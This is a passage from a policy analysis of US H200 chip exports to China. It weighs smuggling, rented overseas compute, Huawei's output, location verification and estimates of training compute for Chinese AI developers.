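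This forecast comes from one unnamed source. Moonshot is losing compute, but American companies have also been blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation.

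Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation slows post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so delays updates to existing models. Losing compute, he says, mainly affects pretraining, the long initial run that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. By this reasoning, Z.ai's recent delay is poor evidence for premise 1. The company missed its November date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, but the rule took effect only on 19 November, and some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Moonshot's expected delay is better evidence because it concerns flagship models and is explicitly tied to the loss of computing power.

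*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the sales, disputes that China is short of compute. It puts China's share of global computing capacity at about a quarter, against 44% for the United States, and says a boom in data-centre construction has left China with a surplus. It also cites the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia as saying that electricity is a tighter constraint than chips. But a national surplus can include older or poorly suited machines that a frontier developer cannot use. ITIF also writes that Chinese companies have strong demand for H200s, which suggests they do not already have all the suitable compute they need.

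### Algorithmic efficiency

A more serious challenge to premise 1 is that developers can get better results from the same chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, because developers keep finding more efficient algorithms, model designs and ways to run finished models. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by managing memory better and using synthetic data (training text generated by an AI model). Chatham House accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but thinks the companies have adapted.

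Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, support this view. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and scores about 126. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth as much compute and scores 137. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and scores 145. GPT-5 scores only five points higher, at 150, although it took 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking by Epoch's rather speculative estimate.

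Those figures cover training runs but not experiments, which can use more compute than training, as OpenAI's case suggests. They also leave out whatever a model learned by distillation from a rival that spent more. Even so, Chinese developers have clearly made good use of limited compute.

Whether this reduces the value of an extra chip is another matter. Suppose that a model's score rises by k points each time its developer doubles either the compute or the efficiency with which it uses that compute:

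score = a + k × log<sub>2</sub>(compute × efficiency)

score = a + k × log<sub>2</sub>(compute) + k × log<sub>2</sub>(efficiency)

Here a is a constant. Efficiency and compute are separate terms, so doubling the compute adds k points however efficient the developer is. DeepSeek's methods explain how it did well with few chips, but on this model they are no reason to think it would gain less than others from having more. Extra compute would help an efficient developer less only if efficient methods stopped working well at larger scale, and the DeepSeek example does not show that.

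Efficiency mainly affects how long a restriction lasts. If efficiency doubles every year, a developer with a quarter of its rival's compute reaches the rival's current performance in two years without buying another chip. Export controls can therefore delay a given capability but can't prevent it permanently. In a recent example of how developers respond to scarcity, Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion.

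### How far Chinese models trail

The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI models depends heavily on the measure used. Stanford's annual AI Index put the best American model just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In October Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He used LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek had scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. He said the Chinese gains raised doubts about the usefulness of chip controls.

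Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28%, on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. New American models account for some of the difference from October, and Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. The percentages are not comparable, because the two benchmarks measure different things. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the same index in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

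Measuring the gap in time gives steadier results. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware cites a later Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but the analysis also includes models from other countries.

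Chinese models lag by about half a year after four years of export controls, but Chinese developers have had American compute throughout that period, from legal purchases, rented servers and smuggled chips. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* describes DeepSeek as dependent on American chips for training. We therefore cannot infer from this lag how far Chinese models would trail without those chips. Chan told VOA that the real benchmark will be models trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether that hardware can sustain long training runs.

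Premise 1 therefore holds. The narrow gap also makes premise 4 more pressing in one respect, because erasing a lead of six or seven months takes less extra compute than erasing a lead of three years.

### Conditions on users and uses

Premise 3 is easiest to establish for the location check, because the check does not detect what a chip computes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS) also assures chip owners that the software could not slow a chip or switch it off.

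The export licence does restrict what an authorised owner may do. Besides the bans on military use and the duty to screen remote users, the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule requires the application to list the customer's physical security measures. McGuire adds that exporters must certify that model weights will not be transferred. If that condition covers transfers to the military, it is hard to see how a developer like DeepSeek, which publishes its weights for anyone to download, could meet it.

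Someone would have to check these conditions inside China, and it is not obvious who could. Buyers are supposed to screen their own clients, but the likely buyers include cloud companies such as Tencent, which the Pentagon classifies as a Chinese military company. IAPS says exporters cannot confirm that the chips are physically secure or that Chinese cloud companies enforce the rules. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the relevant certifications by methods it considers appropriate, but it does not name any. Its inspectors could not work in a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent. Phillips-Robins expects that the United States would struggle to stop chips from being transferred within China, even after an honest first sale.

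BIS has had trouble with the easier task of vetting buyers before the sale. The New York Times visited the address of one approved company, New Matrix, in an industrial park near Beijing and found the building empty. The park's managers had no record of the company, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Its owners have ties to a private equity firm that Washington restricted in 2024. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that more than 30% of approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. This figure somewhat overstates the lapse, because Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD joined the current list only in June, after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent, with 150,000 chips, had been on it since January 2025. The Information's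 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Better vetting and more inspectors could reduce these failures. But the rule is written for customers who will train and run AI models on the chips, and it regulates only who may do so. Premise 3 therefore holds completely for capability transfer under the current rules, though it might not under rules that limited the amount of computation or required restrictions built into the chip.

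### Four versions of the harm

Gains in Chinese AI could harm American security in different ways, but the most commonly cited harm is military. IAPS cites scholars who found dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Procurement records also show interest in AI for command and control, surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes for psychological operations. A civilian company can therefore strengthen the military by training a better model, even if it gives the military no chips. Horowitz argues that military competition may peak well before commercial competition does, because many American military leaders believe that Xi Jinping wants the capacity to invade Taiwan by 2027.

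The American Security Project's *AI ARMS RACE 02* disagrees. It argues that the H200 lets the Chinese military do nothing it could not already do with its existing American chips, domestic substitutes and clusters of older hardware. It adds that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, can make more than enough chips for commercial demand, so the military must have had all it needs for some time. The second claim looks doubtful because Moonshot reportedly cannot find enough computing power in China, and Triolo says the domestic industry still struggles to supply enough for training. But part of the argument holds if Beijing gives its military priority for chips, because additional imports then go mostly to civilian companies. The military would gain mainly from better civilian models, and how much it gains would depend on how much those models improve and how well officers can use them.

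In the commercial version of the argument, McGuire fears that with enough chips China could build data centres around the world and compete with American cloud companies, in what he calls an "AI Belt and Road". The January rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres abroad, but he points out that using H200s in China would free Chinese-made chips for use overseas. Lost sales are an economic harm, but they become a security harm only if revenue turns into a lasting technological lead. That link is weak at present. Lea expects that a price war among more than 1,100 language models could keep China's AI industry unprofitable until 2030.

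For cyber capability, the timing of the gain may matter more than its size. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to an attacker until defenders repair them, so the side that has such a model first can attack or make repairs before the other side is ready. Compute helps both to train the model and to run many copies at once, and a chip that never leaves its licensed address in China can be used to attack computers anywhere. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese releases were falling short, especially in cybersecurity. If so, the American lead in this area is worth protecting, but nobody has shown how many H200s China would need to close the gap.

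Finally, frontier models may be dangerous no matter who builds them, because developers may lose control of them or criminals may misuse them. The Korea Times reports that both governments have expressed growing concern about AI's risks. A chip sale could increase this danger by adding another capable developer and leaving American companies less time for safety work before a competitor catches up. If Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights, nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release. But this reasoning also applies to American chip buyers, so it supports limits on frontier training everywhere. It is a reason to single out exports to China only if Chinese developers are less careful or harder to regulate.

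### The case that sales keep China dependent

Supporters of the sales say that the four premises leave out what the United States gains. They argue that selling chips takes customers away from Chinese chipmakers, pays for American research and keeps Chinese developers on American technology. ITIF, which gives the most detailed account, explains that Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, a software platform with many ready-made tools, while Huawei's chips use a different platform called CANN. A developer who switches has to rewrite and retest code, and may not want to switch back. On this view, a ban forces Chinese developers to switch and gives Huawei the customers it needs to improve. ITIF even opposes the 25% fee on sales because it makes American chips less competitive.

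This argument requires the chips to be useful to Chinese developers, since otherwise nobody would depend on them. The long-term benefit of that dependence has to outweigh the short-term harm in premise 4, so the argument works only if the dependence is real and lasts.

Just Security doubts that buyers would stay dependent on American chips. It compares chips to generators rather than to an electricity company, because the manufacturer has no say over what a generator powers once it is sold, and the buyer can replace it later. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips and has since moved most of its computing to Amazon's and Google's chips. Google also moved away from Nvidia for its Gemini models. If American companies could do this without political pressure, Chinese companies with government backing probably can too. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations says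 that China buys today to learn, "with the intention to build tomorrow".

Events since January support the sceptics. In February, Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 policy helped Chinese companies overcome their shortage of compute for frontier training but did not seem to slow China's drive to build its own chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August Beijing was admitting H200s case by case, while requiring companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Chinese chips had taken over much of the market by then. Beijing can limit how much its companies depend on American chips even when Washington allows the sales.

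Supporters are right that restrictions also speed up China's switch to domestic chips. Chan expects the November rule to widen the gap between Chinese and American models in the near term, but thinks the switch could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The United States may therefore have to choose between slowing Chinese AI now and keeping some influence later, although it would probably keep little influence if Beijing is pushing its companies towards domestic chips either way.

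Revenue from chip sales to China seems to contribute only modestly to American research. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were about 2% of its data-centre revenue last quarter. Selling the full cap of almost 900,000 H200s at around $27,000 each would bring in about $24 billion, less than 6% of what Nvidia's data-centre business would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Nvidia does not need that money to keep developing chips.

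### If a premise holds only in part

The objection fails if any of its premises is entirely false. If a premise is partly true, that usually changes how many chips the seller can safely sell or which safeguards the seller needs.

If the United States sells 200,000 chips and 150,000 of them replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented, the sale adds 50,000 chips to China's total. Phillips-Robins expects a good deal of replacement if sales stay in the low hundreds of thousands, but a sale of several million chips would exceed the number China could replace. If each additional chip helps a developer less than the one before, a seller can also sell more chips before the developer's gain reaches the limit the seller will accept. In both cases, the gain depends mainly on the size of the sale, which a location check does not limit.

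Verification becomes more valuable if authorised use can be restricted, even partly. For example, a chip that reported large training runs would let the seller object to those while permitting ordinary commercial work. This would help more with harms from training new models than with harms from running existing ones, such as a military tool built on a model that is already public.

The remedy also depends on which version of premise 4 one accepts. Trustworthy buyers and real inspections, if Beijing allowed them, might satisfy someone worried only about weapons work, but not someone worried about better civilian models, because even an honest buyer would train those.

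This makes McGuire's claim that no policy can meet all four of his tests look weaker. BIS can count chips before they leave the United States, so it can implement a cap and enforce it at the border. A low enough cap would also protect American security, because the rival's gain would be small. Such a policy would be more permissive than a ban but far less so than the January rule, and McGuire could fairly reply that this is not what he means by "permissive". His claim is plausible for sales of a million chips, but he has not shown that it holds for sales of fifty thousand.

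## Whether imported chips add to a rival's computing power

The uplift from a chip sale is the difference between two worlds, one in which the sale goes ahead and one in which it does not. Total sales overstate uplift whenever the buyer would have found other chips. A Chinese company that cannot get an H200 may buy a Huawei chip, buy a smuggled Nvidia chip, or rent computing power in another country, and the seller has to subtract whatever the sale replaces:

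net addition = chips sold × (1 − share that replaces other chips)

Suppose Nvidia sells 500,000 chips to China. If 20% of them replace chips the buyers would have had anyway, the net addition is 400,000. If 80% do, it is 100,000. Nobody can observe the replacement share directly, because that would require knowing how many chips the buyers would have had without the sale.

The share also depends on which substitute the buyer gives up. When a company buys an H200 instead of a smuggled chip, one fewer smuggled chip enters China. But if it buys the H200 instead of a Huawei chip, Huawei can sell that chip to the next customer in line, and China ends up with both. Imports replace Chinese chips in China's total only if Chinese factories then make fewer of them.

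### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of Chinese computing power it could identify. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. An H200 counts as about one, since it does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory.

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
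|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

*Estimates by ChinaTalk in H100-equivalents, excluding orders for the H200.*

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, well below ITIF's estimate of a quarter for China's share.

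A second ChinaTalk estimate started from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It found that they need at least about 558,000, then assumed that they use only 20% of their whole stock at any time. If they use 40%, the estimate falls to 1.4 million, so its agreement with the first estimate is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Chinese-made chips

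Estimates of China's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. According to McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Commerce Department said in June that China would make 200,000 that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. But in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips alone. Epoch AI gives 800,000.

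Foreign parts probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. Chinese buyers had also stockpiled 13 million memory stacks, mostly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of them in the month between the US announcing memory controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. If the Commerce Department was counting only what China could make from its own parts, both estimates could be roughly right. The higher estimate is more useful for measuring uplift, because a chip with Samsung memory adds as much computing power as a wholly Chinese one.

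Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure for another reason, arguing that the chipmaker SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025, but that is close to what the firm forecast for 2026 when it assumed that Huawei would have only Chinese memory left.

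The 2026 forecast turned out to be much too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Half of them are 950PRs, which probably use a slower type of memory that China can make in quantity. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when an AI model reads the user's prompt, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic. Another 430,000 chips use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

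Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei sell many chips but add little computing power relative to the number sold. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip unit has sold 470,000 chips, equivalent to only about 70,500 H100s. Together, the chipmakers other than Huawei account for about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Memory is therefore the main limit on Chinese output, and the shortage may worsen before it eases. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, Huawei has moved the launch of its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter. Launching the chip earlier does not increase the supply of memory.

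Rising prices also suggest a shortage. In September, CNews, a Russian outlet relaying Reuters, reported that Chinese makers had raised prices by 20% to 50% in two months. Part of the increase reflects the rising cost of memory, so it does not prove that demand has grown. But Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company has no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home exceeds what it can supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

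### Smuggled chips

Researchers can't count smuggled chips, so they estimate the number by simulation. They give each unknown quantity, such as the size of an undetected shipment, a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is the estimate, and the spread of results shows how uncertain it is.

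The CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, which supporters of location verification often cite, comes from this method. Its 90% range is about 17,500 to 780,000. A similar ChinaTalk simulation for 2025 gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000 until American prosecutors alleged that people at Super Micro had plotted to send $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Since one criminal case raised the estimate by 30%, it is a rough guide at best, though people outside government probably couldn't do much better.

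Even a rough estimate of smuggling sets an upper limit on how much of it a sale can replace. If 500,000 licensed H200s had ended all the smuggling that ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, they would have replaced 312,000 H100-equivalents, or 62% of the sale. For that share to reach 80%, the buyers would also have to give up a good deal of rented computing power.

Legal sales of H200s would not end smuggling, because smugglers also sell better chips. The most popular smuggled product in 2025 was the B200, a Blackwell chip about 2.5 times as powerful as the H100. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) assumes that legal sales of a Blackwell chip would remove the need to smuggle Blackwells, but that smugglers would still bring some in if China could legally buy only H200s.

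Smugglers also move chip parts. Patel and colleagues describe companies that supplied China with non-working chips carrying usable memory. A location check on Nvidia's accelerators would not detect this trade because the non-working chips never go online.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can rent computing power from a data-centre company in, say, Malaysia. The developer sends its data and programs over the internet, the company's chips run them, and the developer downloads the results, which may include the weights of a new model.

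For years this seemed to be legal. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover computing services because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Megaspeed alone bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years for its data centres in Malaysia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

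Rented chips are the largest source in ChinaTalk's count, at 36% of the total. The Institute for Progress expects a smaller share, a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with them. This seems mistaken, because the chips that constantly exchange results during training are all inside the data centre, so a slower link to China matters little. Moonshot reportedly already trains its models on rented chips overseas.

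BIS's November 2026 rule now requires a licence for such rentals above about 750 H100s (formally, 12 million units of total processing performance), counted at one data centre or across several that share work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the other main terms:

- The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world and access through intermediaries.
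- It applies to chips that are already installed if their operator later starts renting them out in this way.
- BIS reviews applications case by case, so it has not banned the rentals outright.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users, can qualify for an exclusion.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. Otherwise, a developer could pay a foreign contractor to do the training.

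A company could still rent fewer than 750 chips from each of many unconnected data centres. This would be enough for small experiments or for answering customers' requests, but it would be much less useful for a single large training run.

The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now says these rentals have been illegal since 2023, when it restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. That position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over cloud access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the law.

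If BIS refuses most licences and Chinese companies cannot get round the rule, they could lose access to roughly a million H100-equivalents of rented computing power, more than Huawei will make in 2026. The January rule would let Nvidia sell them almost 900,000 H200s. Washington would then be replacing the computing power it had just taken away with chips it controls less. The operator of a rented chip can cut off the customer, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that cloud access lets the American government see what Chinese companies are doing. Neither is true of an H200 in a Chinese data centre. A sale that replaces rented chips one for one therefore makes China's supply more secure, even though it adds nothing to the total.

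### Whether sales displace Chinese chipmakers

IFP argues that almost all American chips sold to China add to its supply rather than replace Chinese chips. Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so imports fill orders that would otherwise go unfilled. Beijing also protects its chipmakers by requiring purchases of domestic chips and restricting foreign ones, so Huawei will have customers regardless of what the United States sells. On this view, exports increase China's computing power now without slowing its progress towards making its own chips.

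Supporters of sales, such as ITIF and Nvidia, reply that the comparison must cover several years, because H200s would take customers and revenue that Huawei needs to improve its chips. If so, a sale that adds 400,000 chips in 2026 might add far less by 2030.

Chinese companies would probably choose H200s if they could. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs more than $37,000 after the latest price rise and does half as much arithmetic as an H100. At the planned price of around $27,000, an H200 offers nearly three times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreated.

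Market share is poor evidence of displacement, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia leaves even if Huawei makes no more chips. As long as memory limits Huawei's output, competition from the H200 is more likely to reduce its prices than the number of chips it makes. For example, if H200 sales pushed down Huawei's average price by $2,000, it would lose $3 billion in revenue on 1.5 million chips but still make the same number. Some of that money might have paid for research, though Beijing could replace it with subsidies.

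IFP therefore has the better case for 2026 and probably 2027. Displacement becomes more plausible once Chinese companies can make enough memory, because Huawei could then expand production if it had more customers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory supply as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

Unsold Ascends or cancelled orders after a large delivery of H200s would suggest that imports displace Huawei's chips. If Huawei kept selling everything it made and did not change its investment plans, that would support IFP's view. Displacement may be less likely in training than in inference, because Chinese developers still depend largely on Nvidia for training, while DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. A new H200 might take little business from Huawei if its owner would otherwise have trained on another Nvidia chip.

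Beijing's behaviour is the most informative evidence so far. In August 2025 it told data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers, and in September it stopped some technology companies from buying the H20. In November, Reuters reported guidance that state-funded data centres should use only Chinese chips and that those less than 30% complete should remove foreign ones (relayed in PC Gamer's *AI space race intensifies as China draws line in the sand*). In 2026 Beijing held back large-scale imports of the H200 and let in a limited number case by case, although IFP had expected this chip to be different because China had no equivalent.

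McGuire considered China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That was a reasonable view in December 2025, but it does not easily explain why Beijing held back the better chips once Washington had approved them, unless it was holding out for Blackwells. A simpler explanation is that Chinese officials believe imported chips would displace domestic ones and want to prevent that. Chan similarly told a House committee that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Protecting Huawei may not be Beijing's only motive, however, because it also fears hidden controls in American chips.

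If that explanation is right, it weakens the case for sales. The United States cannot count on H200s to take customers from Huawei, because Beijing decides how many enter China. Chinese officials have a strong incentive to admit chips that fill a gap and keep out those that would compete with domestic ones. China would then import fewer chips than the American cap allows, but most of them would be a net addition to its computing power.

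### How verification changes the comparison

Location verification affects the uplift from licensed sales because it makes smuggled chips, one of the substitutes, harder to get. Suppose smugglers would bring 300,000 chips into China in a year with no licensed sales, but only 100,000 if there were a licensed sale of 500,000. Suppose also that location checks would stop smuggling completely, and leave aside rented and Chinese-made chips.

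| | Without location checks | With location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips China gets with no licensed sale | 300,000 | 0 |
| Chips China gets with the sale | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| Net addition from the sale | 300,000 | 500,000 |

Verification reduces China's total computing power whether or not the sale goes ahead, so the United States is better off with it. But it also increases the net amount that the same sale adds by two-thirds, because the licensed chips no longer replace smuggled ones. Real checks would stop only some of the smuggling, so their effect would be smaller. The November rule on rented chips works the same way, since a Chinese company that cannot rent chips in Malaysia gains more from owning an H200.

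At least for China, better verification is therefore a reason to export fewer chips. In a third country such as Malaysia, checks reduce the share of chips diverted from each sale, so the United States can sell more for the same risk. In China, they remove one of the best reasons for thinking a sale does little harm, that the buyers would have got the chips anyway. An official who approves 500,000 H200s for that reason should approve fewer once the checks work.

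Verification strengthens Washington's bargaining position, though each large delivery weakens it. A buyer that cannot turn to smugglers has more reason to accept conditions on its next licence, and more to lose if BIS refuses it.

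## How much capability a given number of chips provides

What a rival gains from extra chips depends on how it divides them between training models, running experiments and serving customers, since a chip used for one is unavailable for the others.

### A training run on 100,000 H200s

Suppose a Chinese developer has 100,000 H200s in one data centre. That is slightly more than the 89,000 chips that Nvidia's licensed third-quarter sales to China could amount to. At the planned price of around $27,000 each, they would cost $2.7 billion.

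Nvidia's product page lists the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but an ordinary training run can use only half of that. In a footnote to the chip's datasheet, Nvidia (2023) explains that the figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because the developer has set those weights to zero. Without the shortcut, the peak is about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), the 100,000 chips perform:

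9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 7.78 million × 100,000 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The 40% utilisation is an assumption. At 30% the total would be 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could double the peak speed and reach about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> if utilisation stayed the same. However, IFP (the Institute for Progress) found that most developers in 2025 still trained with 16-bit numbers.

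The table shows how long the same chips would take to repeat some well-known training runs.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 44 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 146 days |

*Compute estimates by Epoch AI. Times assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.*

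Epoch AI labels the figure for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative" and thinks the true value probably lies between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Figures for DeepSeek-V3 are firmer because the company published them. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, told Congress in 2025 that DeepSeek had reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H200s. A hundred thousand H200s could do the same work in 28 hours.

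As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capability index according to its *Our latest work*. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued after Grok 4, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about 16 times the size of the 90-day run on H200s.

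With 100,000 H200s, a Chinese developer would probably not be ahead on training run size, since Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027. But a run on that many chips would be more than 70 times as large as the one for Kimi K2 Thinking. Several Chinese internet companies had reportedly obtained 10,000 H200s each by November, and even that number could perform about seven times as much computation in 90 days as training that model took.

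Running a cluster of this size in China looks feasible. IFP's figures for an eight-chip H200 server imply that 100,000 chips and their servers would draw up to about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a working site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of computing equipment, though its Huawei chips provide the equivalent of only 81,000 H100s. The H200's age is not a serious obstacle either. IFP reports that Hopper chips, such as the H200, made up most of the computing power in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025.

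### Experiments before the main run

A larger training run does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had found.

Developers look for those improvements by training smaller models with different designs and comparing the results. They commit to a long run only when they are confident in the method. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called these tests essential before an expensive run.

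The owner of 100,000 H200s could use all of them for a 90-day main training run and have 275 days left in the year. If each experiment took 1% as much compute as the main run, the owner could run about 300 experiments in the remaining time. The owner could instead use a quarter of the chips for the main run and the rest for research and customers. The 90-day run would then total about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly half the estimated training compute of Claude Opus 4.

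Outsiders usually can't observe how a developer splits its computing capacity between research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presented estimates of this split for five leading developers. For most Chinese buyers, outsiders know at most how many chips were sold and have to guess how they are used.

### The Institute for Progress models

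IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how chip exports would change the compute ratio between the United States and China. It modelled sales of the B30A, a proposed chip with half the speed of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price, and concluded that a Chinese developer could match an American cluster of B300s by buying more B30As, for about 20% more money.

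The model covers only chips made in 2026 and converts them all to B300-equivalents according to total processing performance. It assumes that American companies design 6.89 million B300-equivalents and that Chinese companies make 167,000. American buyers get 75% of the American chips that do not go to China, and buyers in partner countries get the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the ratio is:

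(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

Adamson and colleagues then vary how many chips reach China and whether supply is elastic. If it is, chipmakers produce extra chips for China; otherwise, every chip sold to China is one fewer for other buyers.

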